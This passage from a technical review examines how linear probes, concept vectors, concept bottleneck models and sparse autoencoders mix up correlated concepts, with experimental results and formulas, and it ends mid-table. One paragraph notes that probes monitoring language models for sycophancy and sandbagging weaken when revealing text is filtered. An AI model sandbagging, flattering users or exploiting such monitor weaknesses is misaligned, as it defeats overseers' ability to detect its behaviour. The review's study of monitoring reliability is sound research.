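As κ increased, the concept scores became less valid, yet AUROC rose in CEBaB and both Amazon settings, and in BiasBios between κ = 0.7 and 0.9. AUROC also did not reliably identify the less confounded probes among those trained at the same κ. At κ = 0.9, its rank correlation with edit sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for CEBaB on Gemma to +0.38 for BiasBios on Gemma. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC therefore tended to reduce confounding in the restaurant reviews and increase it in the biographies. Testing whether a probe responds to its target did not help identify less confounded probes either, because every near-best CEBaB probe responded almost fully or more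 than fully to edits of the service opinion (0.84 to 1.19), regardless of its sensitivity to food.

The results at κ = 0.7 suggest that the increase is steeper at higher κ. This value is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9 on both the κ and ρ scales, so half of a linear increase would come below it. The middle of the CEBaB range rises from 0.15 at κ = 0.5 to 0.35 at 0.7 and 0.68 at 0.9, so about 37% of the increase comes in the lower half. The same calculation gives between 24 and 38% for the other settings. These percentages are rough because the set of near-best probes changes with κ.

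Klein's results match the least-squares model with two noisy features. Flipping the confound in those data moves a linear probe's score by 2w_conf, and the target classes are 2w_core apart, so edit sensitivity is w_conf/w_core, the ratio of confound weight to core weight. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.8, the formula predicts that 24% of the increase in edit sensitivity occurs below ρ = 0.4 when σ² = 0.1, and 37% when σ² = 1. Klein's probes therefore degrade gradually and at an increasing rate. Klein did not test values between κ = 0.9 and 1, where the formula predicts the steepest rise for a target that is easy to decode.

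For a difference-of-means probe, edit sensitivity rises linearly with ρ. The positive and negative averages differ by the full target feature plus ρ times the confound feature, so edit sensitivity equals ρ if the two features are equally strong and orthogonal. In a synthetic test with a weak signal and much noise, Klein found that edit sensitivity rose from about 0 at κ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at κ = 0.9 for every standard probe. The noise made the more flexible probes behave much like the difference-of-means probe.

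The increase at ρ = 0.4 appears to conflict with Mueller and colleagues' finding that their probes were stable up to correlations of 0.5. Different measures may explain the disagreement. On uncorrelated test data, the score T + αN has a correlation of 1/√(1 + α²) with the target, which is still 0.98 at α = 0.2 and 0.89 at α = 0.5. A measure based on this correlation would therefore change very little, even when edits show a clear shift.

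### First-person wording and negation

The confound could come from the language model instead of the probe's training data. If people often write "not" in bad reviews, a language model may represent negation and negative opinion similarly, and any probe might then mix them up. Klein could check this because both Amazon settings use the same collection of reviews and the same target. Negation accompanies negative opinions in ordinary reviews, but first-person wording does not.

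At κ = 0.9, first-person edits shifted the scores of competitive probes (those within 0.05 of the best AUROC) by a median of 0.12 to 0.17 across the two models, while negation edits shifted them by 0.05 to 0.06. The increases over κ = 0.5 were 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. The probes relied on first person at least as strongly as on negation, even though only negation has a natural link to the target, so the correlation in the probes' training sample must have produced most of the reliance.

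The negation results also show why the sign of a shift matters. The median absolute shift from negation edits was 0.07 to 0.09 at both κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.9, compared with 0.03 for placebo edits. At κ = 0.5, however, removing a negation made reviews score as more negative, the opposite of what reliance on negation would cause. Klein's explanation is that replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion harsher. If so, a probe that measures opinion correctly should respond to the edit.

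### What remains without a correlation in the training data

At κ = 0.5, the net shift mostly disappeared except on CEBaB, where near-best Qwen probes still had an edit sensitivity of up to 0.28. The median among competitive probes was only 0.07, but shifts in opposite directions in different reviews offset each other in this measure. Ignoring direction, the median shift was 0.25, against 0.06 for placebo edits. Part of this gap may arise because the human rewrites changed more of the text than the placebos did.

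Klein traces some of the remaining sensitivity to the way the model represents the two opinions. Let u be the direction in which activations move when the opinion of the service changes, and v the direction for food. A difference-of-means probe trained on uncorrelated data uses u as its weights. Changing the food opinion then moves the score by u · v, and the service classes are u · u apart, so edit sensitivity is

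(u · v) / (u · u) = cos(u, v) · ‖v‖ / ‖u‖.

In CEBaB, the cosine between the directions for the two opinions was 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one opinion responds strongly to the other even if its training data are perfectly balanced. This geometry predicted the food sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11.

Logistic regression can avoid most of the overlap by choosing weights that respond to u and not to v, if the target is clear enough. Klein picked one logistic probe for each model by its accuracy on separate development data. At κ = 0.5, the chosen probe's edit sensitivity was 0.13 on Qwen and nearly zero on Gemma. In the synthetic data, where the signal was weak, logistic probes also inherited the overlap. As the overlap grew from none to its highest level, edit sensitivity rose by between 0.83 and 0.87, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed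 by at most 0.03.

### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Training on uncorrelated data removes most of the systematic error. The best AUROC on CEBaB is lower at κ = 0.5 than at κ = 0.9 (0.924 against 0.966 on Qwen), but the gap is not a fair measure of how much worse the probes are, because at κ = 0.5 the confound can no longer help on the test data. The practical difficulty is collecting the examples, since an auditor needs labels for the confound and enough counterexamples to balance the sample.

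If the training data must stay correlated, an auditor can fit many probes and select one by its AUROC on counterexamples. This selection also requires confound labels, but only on the development data. The auditor can also erase the confound before fitting. Within each target class, Klein computed the difference between the average activations with and without the confound. Klein then removed these directions from the activations and fitted a logistic probe. The table shows the edit sensitivity of the selected probes at κ = 0.9, averaged over three training samples, with the change in AUROC in brackets.

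| Setting and model | Selected by overall AUROC | Selected by AUROC on counterexamples | Same selection, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| CEBaB, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| BiasBios, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| BiasBios, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
| Amazon negation, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |
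| Amazon negation, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
| Amazon first person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Amazon first person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

Selection alone removed a fifth to two fifths of the sensitivity in settings where the usual choice of probe was clearly confounded. Erasure helped more and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. When erased probes were available, the counterexample rule always picked one. Selecting the near-best probe with the least leakage worked about as well in most settings, but among standard probes it made the negation results slightly worse.

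A third of the distance between classes remained after erasure on CEBaB with Qwen. One possible reason is that the method estimates the confound's direction from few counterexamples, about 100 in each target class at κ = 0.9. It also removes only differences in average activation.

Selecting by counterexamples reduced AUROC more in a fifth setting, which Klein reports separately because the judges rejected most of its edits. The target was whether an online comment is toxic, and the confound was whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. At κ = 0.9, the near-best probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on counterexamples, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. With erased probes included, selecting by counterexamples lowered edit sensitivity on Qwen from 0.43 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by 0.034. With probes that used only the activations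 at the last token, selection among the standard probes lowered edit sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 and reduced AUROC by 0.156. Toxicity was harder to decode than the other targets, so AUROC fell further when the probes could not use the confound.

All of these remedies require the auditor to name the confound first, so a probe that passes a test for food may still respond to review length. For auditors who use probes to monitor language models, a likely confound is text that openly describes or reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

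## Concept vectors and concept-based models

### The caption experiment of 2018

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), by Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and others, includes an early test of an interpretability method against a planted confound of varying strength. They trained image classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written into the picture. The caption always named the class for one network, while for others a random word replaced the correct caption with a set probability. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both, and their new method, TCAV, was meant to show which.

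TCAV stands for testing with concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is the weight vector v of a linear probe that separates example images of a concept from other images. TCAV uses it to measure how the model's output changes when the activations move a tiny step along v. For an input x with activations a, this rate of change is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the rest of the network, from those activations to the score for a class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. Vectors trained on random images usually score close to 0.5. A score well above that suggests that the concept raises the class score, and one well below suggests that it lowers it.

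The team tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the object or the caption. Accuracy should stay high if the network relied on the object and fall if it relied on the caption. The TCAV scores broadly agreed with the results. For cabs, the object scored higher than the caption in every network, while for cucumbers the caption sometimes mattered.

The networks' training data contained the correlation, so a higher caption score could be correct. A handful of noise levels is also too few to show the shape of a curve. Janizek and others later tested Visual Concept Ranking at five correlation settings.

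### Red triangles

In the caption experiment, the vectors themselves could be trained on clean examples. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined vectors that mix two concepts. They call a vector entangled with a second concept if images of that second concept also score higher along it than images without the concept. Their synthetic dataset, Elements, consists of pictures containing four objects, each with its own colour, shape and texture. They made three versions:

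- Every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- Only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- All triangles are red, and nothing else is.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on each of three versions of a dataset, which permitted different combinations of three colours and four shapes. If the permitted combinations are equally common, the correlation ρ between "red" and "triangle" is 0 in one version, 0.5 in another and 1 in the third. They compared the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The vectors had no positive similarity at ρ = 0 and a small positive similarity at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated vectors for a single concept.

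The cosine seems to rise late and steeply, although three points are too few to establish this. If each vector were the difference between average activations, and colour and shape were orthogonal and equally strong features, the cosine would already be about 0.8 at ρ = 0.5. The vectors in this experiment came from linear classifiers, which can make better use of counterexamples.

The correlation was in both the network's training data and the images used to fit the vectors, because the examples of "red" contained only red objects that occur in the same version of the dataset. At ρ = 0.5, every example of "red" therefore showed red triangles. The experiment cannot distinguish a network that represents the two concepts similarly from a vector that mixes them up.

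For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.5, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour. But the network could still rely partly on red. In this version of the dataset, every red striped object is a triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence would make no mistakes on images that follow the same rule. Testing the network on images of red striped circles would show whether it relies on red. Nicolson and colleagues did not report this TCAV test at ρ = 1.

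### How counting signs affects the curve

TCAV counts how often S(x) is positive and ignores its size, so slight entanglement can produce a high score. Suppose a network uses the triangle and has no consistent response to red. Moving the activations along the true triangle direction changes the output by 1 for every image. Moving them along the true red direction changes it by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the learned "red" vector is the red direction plus ρ times the triangle direction, as for a difference of means with equally strong features, the TCAV score for "red" is

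Φ(ρ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives values from this formula.

| ρ | TCAV score at s = 0.1 | TCAV score at s = 0.5 | TCAV score at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

When s is small, the false score jumps to its maximum at the bottom of the range and stays there, although the vector changes gradually. When s is large, the score rises slowly. In the extreme case, a layer has no nonlinear step after it, so the gradient is the same for every image and a single vector can score only 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out.

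Some errors occur without a planted correlation. In Elements, the measured influence of the concept "cross" on a class was positive at one layer and negative at the next. Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of negative examples can also entangle concept vectors. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for clinical features in a skin-cancer classifier. With random images as negatives, the vectors were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60 to 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" then resembled the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", more than any other. The two vectors shared their negative images, so both may have detected vascular structures of any kind. Vectors for possible confounds,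 such as rulers and dark corners, were more accurate than those for clinical features, at 80 to 90%.

### Vectors that detect an object's surroundings

Natural photographs contain correlations that nobody added deliberately, such as horses appearing with pasture. *Probing the Probes* tested how much concept vectors depend on these correlations, using 148 kinds of object and a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. For each object, the researchers trained an ordinary vector on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then found 50 other images that lacked the object but that the vector wrongly accepted, and trained a second vector to recognise these false positives.

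The second vector's training data contained no positive examples of the object, yet it classified images of the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary vector. The two vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

Some of this similarity follows from the procedure. The false positives were images with high scores along the first vector, so a classifier trained to recognise them will tend to find a similar direction, whatever the first vector represents. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones and measured accuracy again. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

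| How the vector was trained | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Linear classifier, position ignored | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Outlines of the object, position ignored | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The ordinary vectors lost most of their advantage over guessing. Vectors trained to match the object's outline lost much less, but they were less accurate to begin with. Reliance on the background may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because pasted backgrounds look unnatural and some objects covered as little as 1% of the image.

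More training images made the linear classifiers more accurate but barely improved the difference of means. If 99 of 100 positive images share a background, the one counterexample barely moves their average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to classify it correctly.

These vectors still gave plausible TCAV scores for at least one concept, "dog". The score was about 0.7 for ImageNet's dog breeds and near 0.5 for most other classes, regardless of how the researchers trained the vector. A vector can evidently contain a good deal of background and still give higher scores to the right classes. The correlations in this study were in the images used to fit and test the vectors. The researchers did not measure or vary the strength of these correlations, so the results do not show how the scores change as it increases.

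### Forcing correlated vectors apart

If correlated concepts produce similar vectors, one remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from difference-of-means vectors for all concepts and adjust them together. They minimise

L = L_fit + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_fit measures how well the vectors fit the concept labels, and each row of C is one vector. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between the vectors, and I is the identity matrix, so the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The weight α sets how strongly the method enforces this.

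They tested the method on the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, where beards and neckties often appear together, and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. In FunnyBirds, they gave 70% of the birds with each beak type a particular tail and spread the rest evenly over the other tails. If each beak type has its own matching tail, this 70% share corresponds to 0.4 to 0.7 on the common scale, depending on the number of tail types.

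In both datasets, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and their average AUROC fell only slightly. The effect on AUROC varied by concept. In CelebA, the vector for "pale skin" improved most and the one for "young" deteriorated most. A small α raised the average AUROC slightly, but a very large one reduced it drastically, because the vectors became perpendicular without pointing at their concepts.

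AUROC is a weak check here because CelebA's images contain the same correlations that caused the problem. Erogullari and colleagues ran a better test by planting a confound. They added a timestamp to 40% of images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. If half the images showed blond people, ρ would be about 0.49 between timestamp and hair colour and 0.42 between timestamp and box.

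A network trained on these images did badly when every test image had a timestamp, which showed that it had learned the shortcut. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from its activations raised accuracy slightly on timestamped images but clearly lowered it on clean ones. Removing the adjusted vector gave good accuracy on both. The adjusted vector also located the timestamp more precisely, while the ordinary one partly highlighted the box.

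The adjustment's success in finding the right directions depends on how the original vectors were wrong. Let r and t be the true, perpendicular directions of two concepts. If the learned vectors are r + ρt and t + ρr, the nearest perpendicular pair is exactly r and t. If only one vector is contaminated, giving r + ρt and t, the adjustment rotates both by the same angle in opposite directions. This removes about half of the error from the first and introduces an error of the same size into the second.

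The true directions may not be perpendicular either. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for opinions of food and service overlapped strongly, so perpendicular vectors would misrepresent at least one. Erogullari and colleagues varied α over 20 orders of magnitude but kept the correlation fixed, so they did not show how much contamination the method can correct.

### Concept bottleneck models

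All these vectors describe an already trained network. A concept bottleneck model instead has concepts built into it. One part predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and another predicts the final label from those concepts alone. A user can inspect the concept values, or correct one and see how the label changes. Inspecting and correcting these values is useful only if each one contains information about its own concept and little else.

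Correlated concepts make this hard to check, because even a perfect value for "beard" helps to predict "necktie". Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore measure how well each learned concept predicts every true concept, then subtract how well the true labels predict one another. For k concepts, their main impurity score is

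(2/k)·√Σ(A_ij − B_ij)²

where A_ij is the AUROC for predicting true concept j from learned concept i, B_ij is the AUROC for predicting it from the true label of concept i, and the sum runs over all pairs. The score is 0 when the learned concepts predict one another exactly as well as the true labels do.

In a test on five artificial concepts with pairwise correlations of about 0.16, values that contained only their own concept scored 4.7%, and values that also encoded the other four scored 22.6%. Four older measures of how well a model separates concepts each gave nearly the same result in both cases.

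Next, they trained several kinds of model on tabular data and on the image sets dSprites and 3dshapes, with correlations between concepts in the training data. In the image sets, a setting λ controls how many neighbouring pairs of properties are linked, such as an object's angle and its horizontal position. In a linked pair, each value of the first property allows only half the values of the second, drawn mostly from the lower or the upper end. For properties with many values, this gives a ρ of roughly one third. Raising λ adds linked pairs without strengthening any link.

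The study compares impurity at only two levels, no correlation and high correlation, so it doesn't show how impurity changes between them. The methods ranked the same at both levels, with concept bottleneck models having the purest concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also planted a confound, using a dSprites task in which the true concepts fully determine which of eight classes an image belongs to. They gave 75% of the training images a background shade specific to their class. A bottleneck model trained on these images predicted the concepts in clean images about as accurately as a model trained without the confound, but it was much worse at predicting the class. Its concept values were also less pure, meaning they carried more information about other concepts. The researchers infer that the values had carried the background shade to the part of the model that predicts the class.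 The impurity score supports this only indirectly, because it does not test for the background. The experiment used only one confound strength, so it also doesn't show how these effects change as the confound gets stronger.

Some impurity appeared even when the concepts were independent. Concepts were less pure in models whose concept values could be any number than in models restricted to values between 0 and 1. The difference affected user corrections. Replacing randomly chosen concept values with the correct ones made the restricted model more accurate but the unrestricted one less accurate, probably because the correction erased other information that the final part of the model used.

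### Concepts found without labels

Other methods look for concepts without a predefined list. ConceptSHAP, for example, learns a small set of directions from which it can reconstruct a network's activations and predictions. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that such directions may correlate with the predictions without causing them. Their method, HI-Concept, adds a training term that rewards directions whose removal changes the output.

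They tested both methods on 60,000 synthetic images with up to 15 shapes each. Five shapes determined the labels. Each of another five matched one of these with agreement rate κ, and the last five matched the second group in the same way. The images used to train the network and to find the concepts therefore contained the correlation. In the table, "impact" is the average change in the network's output when one concept is removed, and "accuracy change" is the average change in how often the reconstruction reproduces the network's prediction.

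| κ | ρ | ConceptSHAP: impact | HI-Concept: impact | ConceptSHAP: accuracy change | HI-Concept: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.084 | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.123 | 6.0% | 12.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that HI-Concept's advantage grows as confounding increases, and the gap in impact widens from 0.032 to 0.054. But both methods score lowest at κ = 0.65 and recover at 0.75, so they do not appear to degrade steadily. The results also come from a single random seed.

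HI-Concept is trained to find directions with high impact, so a good score on that measure is expected. The experimenters knew which five shapes determined the labels, but these scores do not show whether either method found those shapes or the ones that merely appeared with them.

In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) planted squares, circles and triangles in noisy, wave-like signals and trained networks to classify the signals. Their method groups moments when a network's activations are similar and marks the parts of the signal responsible for each group. They scored how well the marked parts matched the known locations of the planted shapes and whether the concepts rated as important lay on those shapes. They assumed, without measuring it separately, that the networks relied on the planted shapes.

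CENDRe located the shapes about as well as an earlier method, ECLAD-ts, and rated their importance more accurately. A third method, MultiVISION, did badly on both measures. This ranking also held in versions of the data with a confound, at ratios of 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40. If these ratios give the confound's frequency in the two classes, ρ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, so the test can't show whether the methods fail under strong correlation. The ranking could also have stayed the same while all the methods got worse.

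Holzapfel and colleagues repeated each training run with 11 random seeds. In a sensitivity analysis, the seed accounted for about 70% of the variation in how well CENDRe located the shapes. If the seed matters nearly as much in the toy image test, chance could explain that test's dip at κ = 0.65.

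## Sparse autoencoders when features occur together

A sparse autoencoder also finds concepts without labels, but it looks for thousands of them at once. It is a small network that turns a language model's activation vector x into a long, mostly zero list of numbers f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent, and the function σ sets weak entries to zero. A latent's column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, meaning one concept that the language model represents as a direction. On the word "Canada", for example, latents for "country", "North America" and "noun" might be active together.

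The average number of active latents per input is called L0. A Top-K autoencoder keeps the K strongest latents for each input, and a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the same limit on average over a batch. Other versions control L0 through a penalty during training. Many researchers treat L0 as a free choice between a shorter description and a more accurate one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features actually active in the model on an average input. If L0 is lower than that, the autoencoder merges features that occur together.

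### Why merging lowers the loss

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features, A and B. A is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Active features have strength 1, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. If its two latents point exactly along A and B, it reconstructs A alone perfectly but loses B whenever both are active, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6A + 0.4B instead, the error on A alone rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on inputs where both are active falls from 1 to 0.08. The average error drops to 0.15.

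B never occurs alone in this example, so the autoencoder can reduce the error to zero by pointing one latent along A and the other along A + B, which leaves no latent that represents B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct solution is not even a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low. Suppose the latent for feature i tilts by a small amount ε towards feature j. The loss changes by about

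−2ε · P · E[m_i·m_j]

where P is the probability that latent i is active while feature j is present but the sparsity limit excludes its latent. The strengths of the two features in those cases are m_i and m_j. The costs of tilting grow only with ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss.

This proof requires the two features to coincide sometimes, which independent features also do by chance. It also always favours a positive amount of j, because the strengths are positive. In the experiments, however, mixing disappears at zero correlation and becomes negative below it. The likely reason for the difference is the constant b_dec, which the autoencoder in the proof lacks. Suppose all features have strength 1 and are equally common, and the limit excludes latent j in a share q of the cases where feature j is present, whatever else is present. The average amount of feature j missing from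 the reconstruction is then larger when feature i is present than when it is absent, by

q·ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The constant can supply the part that is missing regardless of i, which leaves latent i to supply the difference. To a first approximation, latent i therefore takes on a component of feature j that has the same sign as ρ and grows in proportion to it.

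### Five features and a slightly low L0

The main toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One central feature correlates with each of the other four, which do not correlate with one another. At L0 = 2, the trained autoencoder recovered all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8, so the autoencoder had to leave out about one active feature in ten. They started this autoencoder at the correct solution, so any change had to come from training.

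With a correlation of 0.4, the latents for the four outer features each took on some of the central feature but none of the other outer features. With a correlation of −0.4, they each took on a negative amount of the central feature. The team then varied the correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 and measured mixing as the average cosine similarity between the four outer latents and the central feature. Mixing had the same sign as the correlation and gradually grew in magnitude as the correlation moved away from zero. It was zero only when the correlation was zero, so even weak correlations degraded the latents.

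The sweep could not have used much stronger correlations. If four features are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with a fifth can add up to at most 1, so if all four correlations are equal, each can be at most 0.5. The experiment therefore does not show what happens at correlations of 0.8 or 0.9.

Mixing also depended on how far L0 was from its correct value. At a fixed correlation of 0.4 or −0.4, mixing increased steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

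A larger toy model had 50 features, with random correlations among them and an average of 11 active at a time. At L0 = 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At L0 = 18, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many latents were correct. An autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

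Reconstruction error does not reveal this problem. At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by reconstruction at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to discard the correct one.

### Feature hedging

In 2025 Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described a related problem they called feature hedging, which arises when an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features. A feature without a latent is missing from the reconstruction every time it occurs, so q in the formula above is 1. The latents of correlated features should therefore take on more of the missing feature.

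Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combined the two problems by training autoencoders with 25 latents on the 50-feature model. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Even then, they contained parts of the rarer features. So when an autoencoder is too narrow, choosing the right L0 reduces mixing but does not eliminate it.

The true L0 of a real language model is unknown, so the team looked for a sign of mixing in the autoencoder itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. At layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, this measure suggested an L0 of roughly 200 to 250, while most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling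 out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, because in some layers it hardly changes over a wide range of L0. But simple classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. If the estimate is right, many of the autoencoders that auditors download mix correlated features, including weakly correlated ones.

### Generated sentences with four known concepts

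Toy models assume that features are perpendicular directions, which may not hold in a language model. Mueller and colleagues tested autoencoders on activations from real models while still controlling the correlation. They generated 382,459 training sentences with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by random choices. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, a positive science sentence in the present tense describes a brilliant scientist celebrating remarkable findings.

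Mueller and colleagues describe correlating "science" with "positive" by oversampling positive sentences within science and leaving sentiment evenly spread in the other domains. With four equally common domains, this can raise the correlation between the two labels only to 0.58, even if every science sentence is positive. Reaching 0.9 or 1 therefore also requires making positive sentences rare outside science. Mueller and colleagues chose each sample to come as close as possible to the intended correlation, so the actual correlations at the highest settings may have been lower than intended.

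They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient. For every value of a concept, such as "past tense", this measure works in two steps:

- On training sentences, find the latent whose activation correlates most strongly with the label.
- On the uncorrelated test sentences, compute the correlation between that latent and the label.

The score averages the second correlation over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts. It is 1 if every value has a latent that tracks it perfectly. If a method handles confounding well, its score should be high and stay level as the training correlation rises. Mueller and colleagues also trained probes for comparison and scored their outputs in the same way.

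Probes had the highest scores by a wide margin up to a correlation of 0.9, although their scores declined beyond 0.5. SpADE, an autoencoder that activates latents according to their distance from the input, also held steady up to 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the difference between the activations of two sentences, held steady up to 1. They and the Top-K autoencoders scored highest among the autoencoders, but well below the probes. When Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, the probes again scored highest, then dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9.

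Two of the autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern in how well they reconstructed the uncorrelated test sentences. The table shows the percentage of activation variance each one explained.

| Correlation in training | ReLU | Top-K | SpADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 78.1 | 90.6 |
| 0.1 | 98.6 | 78.1 | 90.5 |
| 0.2 | 98.7 | 78.3 | 90.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 78.2 | 89.5 |
| 0.9 | 98.9 | 76.4 | 84.4 |
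| 1.0 | 99.0 | 73.1 | 84.5 |

Top-K and SpADE lost almost nothing at correlations up to 0.5, but they lost several points at higher correlations. The ReLU autoencoder did not get worse, but it was hardly sparse, since about half of its latents were active at any time. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, none of the three autoencoders lost more than about half a percentage point.

### How far the level curves can be trusted

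Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best type of autoencoder, researchers may not need to worry about a spurious correlation unless it is nearly complete. This seems to contradict the five-feature toy model, where mixing began as soon as the correlation was no longer zero. The discrepancy may partly be because mild mixing hardly changes a correlation with the label, as with the probes. The experiments also differ in sparsity. The Top-K autoencoders kept 128 latents active per token, which may have been enough to avoid the pressure to merge features.

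The score can also fall abruptly when the autoencoder has barely changed. Suppose the "science" latent has a correlation of 0.7 with its label, and the "positive" latent has a correlation of 0.9 with its own. If the sentences used to choose latents carry the planted correlation ρ, the "positive" latent has a correlation of about 0.9ρ with the "science" label. Once ρ passes 0.78, the first step selects the "positive" latent to represent science, and its score on the uncorrelated test sentences is close to zero. A sudden drop near the top of the range could therefore come from choosing the wrong latent. An auditor who picks latents by their correlation with a label would make the same mistake.

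The flat curve for the sparse shift autoencoders also calls for cautious interpretation. Subtracting one sentence's activations from another's cancels what they share and leaves the concepts in which they differ. This helps if some pairs differ in domain but not in sentiment. Mueller and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so at a correlation of exactly 1, any pair that differed in whether the domain was science would also differ in whether the sentiment was positive. No method can separate two such concepts without further assumptions. The score may have stayed flat at 1 because the training data still contained counterexamples.

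These autoencoders also used the final layer of each model, while the others used a middle layer. Pilot experiments suggested that the other types did worse on the final layer, so each type probably had the layer that suited it better, but the comparison still varies both autoencoder type and layer. The correlated samples were subsets of the full set of sentences, and every autoencoder trained for the same number of steps. At higher correlations, an autoencoder may have seen fewer distinct sentences, each more often.

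### Steering and the scores that failed to predict it

A high correlation with a label shows that a latent detects a concept. Researchers also use latents to steer a model, by changing a latent's value and observing how the output changes. Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be precise because the autoencoders also scored high on a second measure, disentanglement, at every correlation strength. A latent has a disentanglement of 1 if it helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The autoencoders' main weakness was that they spread each concept over many latents, so a classifier typically needed about ten to reach its full performance.

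The researchers steered a concept by setting its best latent to five times that latent's highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in every concept. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table shows the averages.

| Autoencoder | Model | Selectivity at correlation 0.1 | Selectivity at correlation 0.9 |
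|---|---|---|---|
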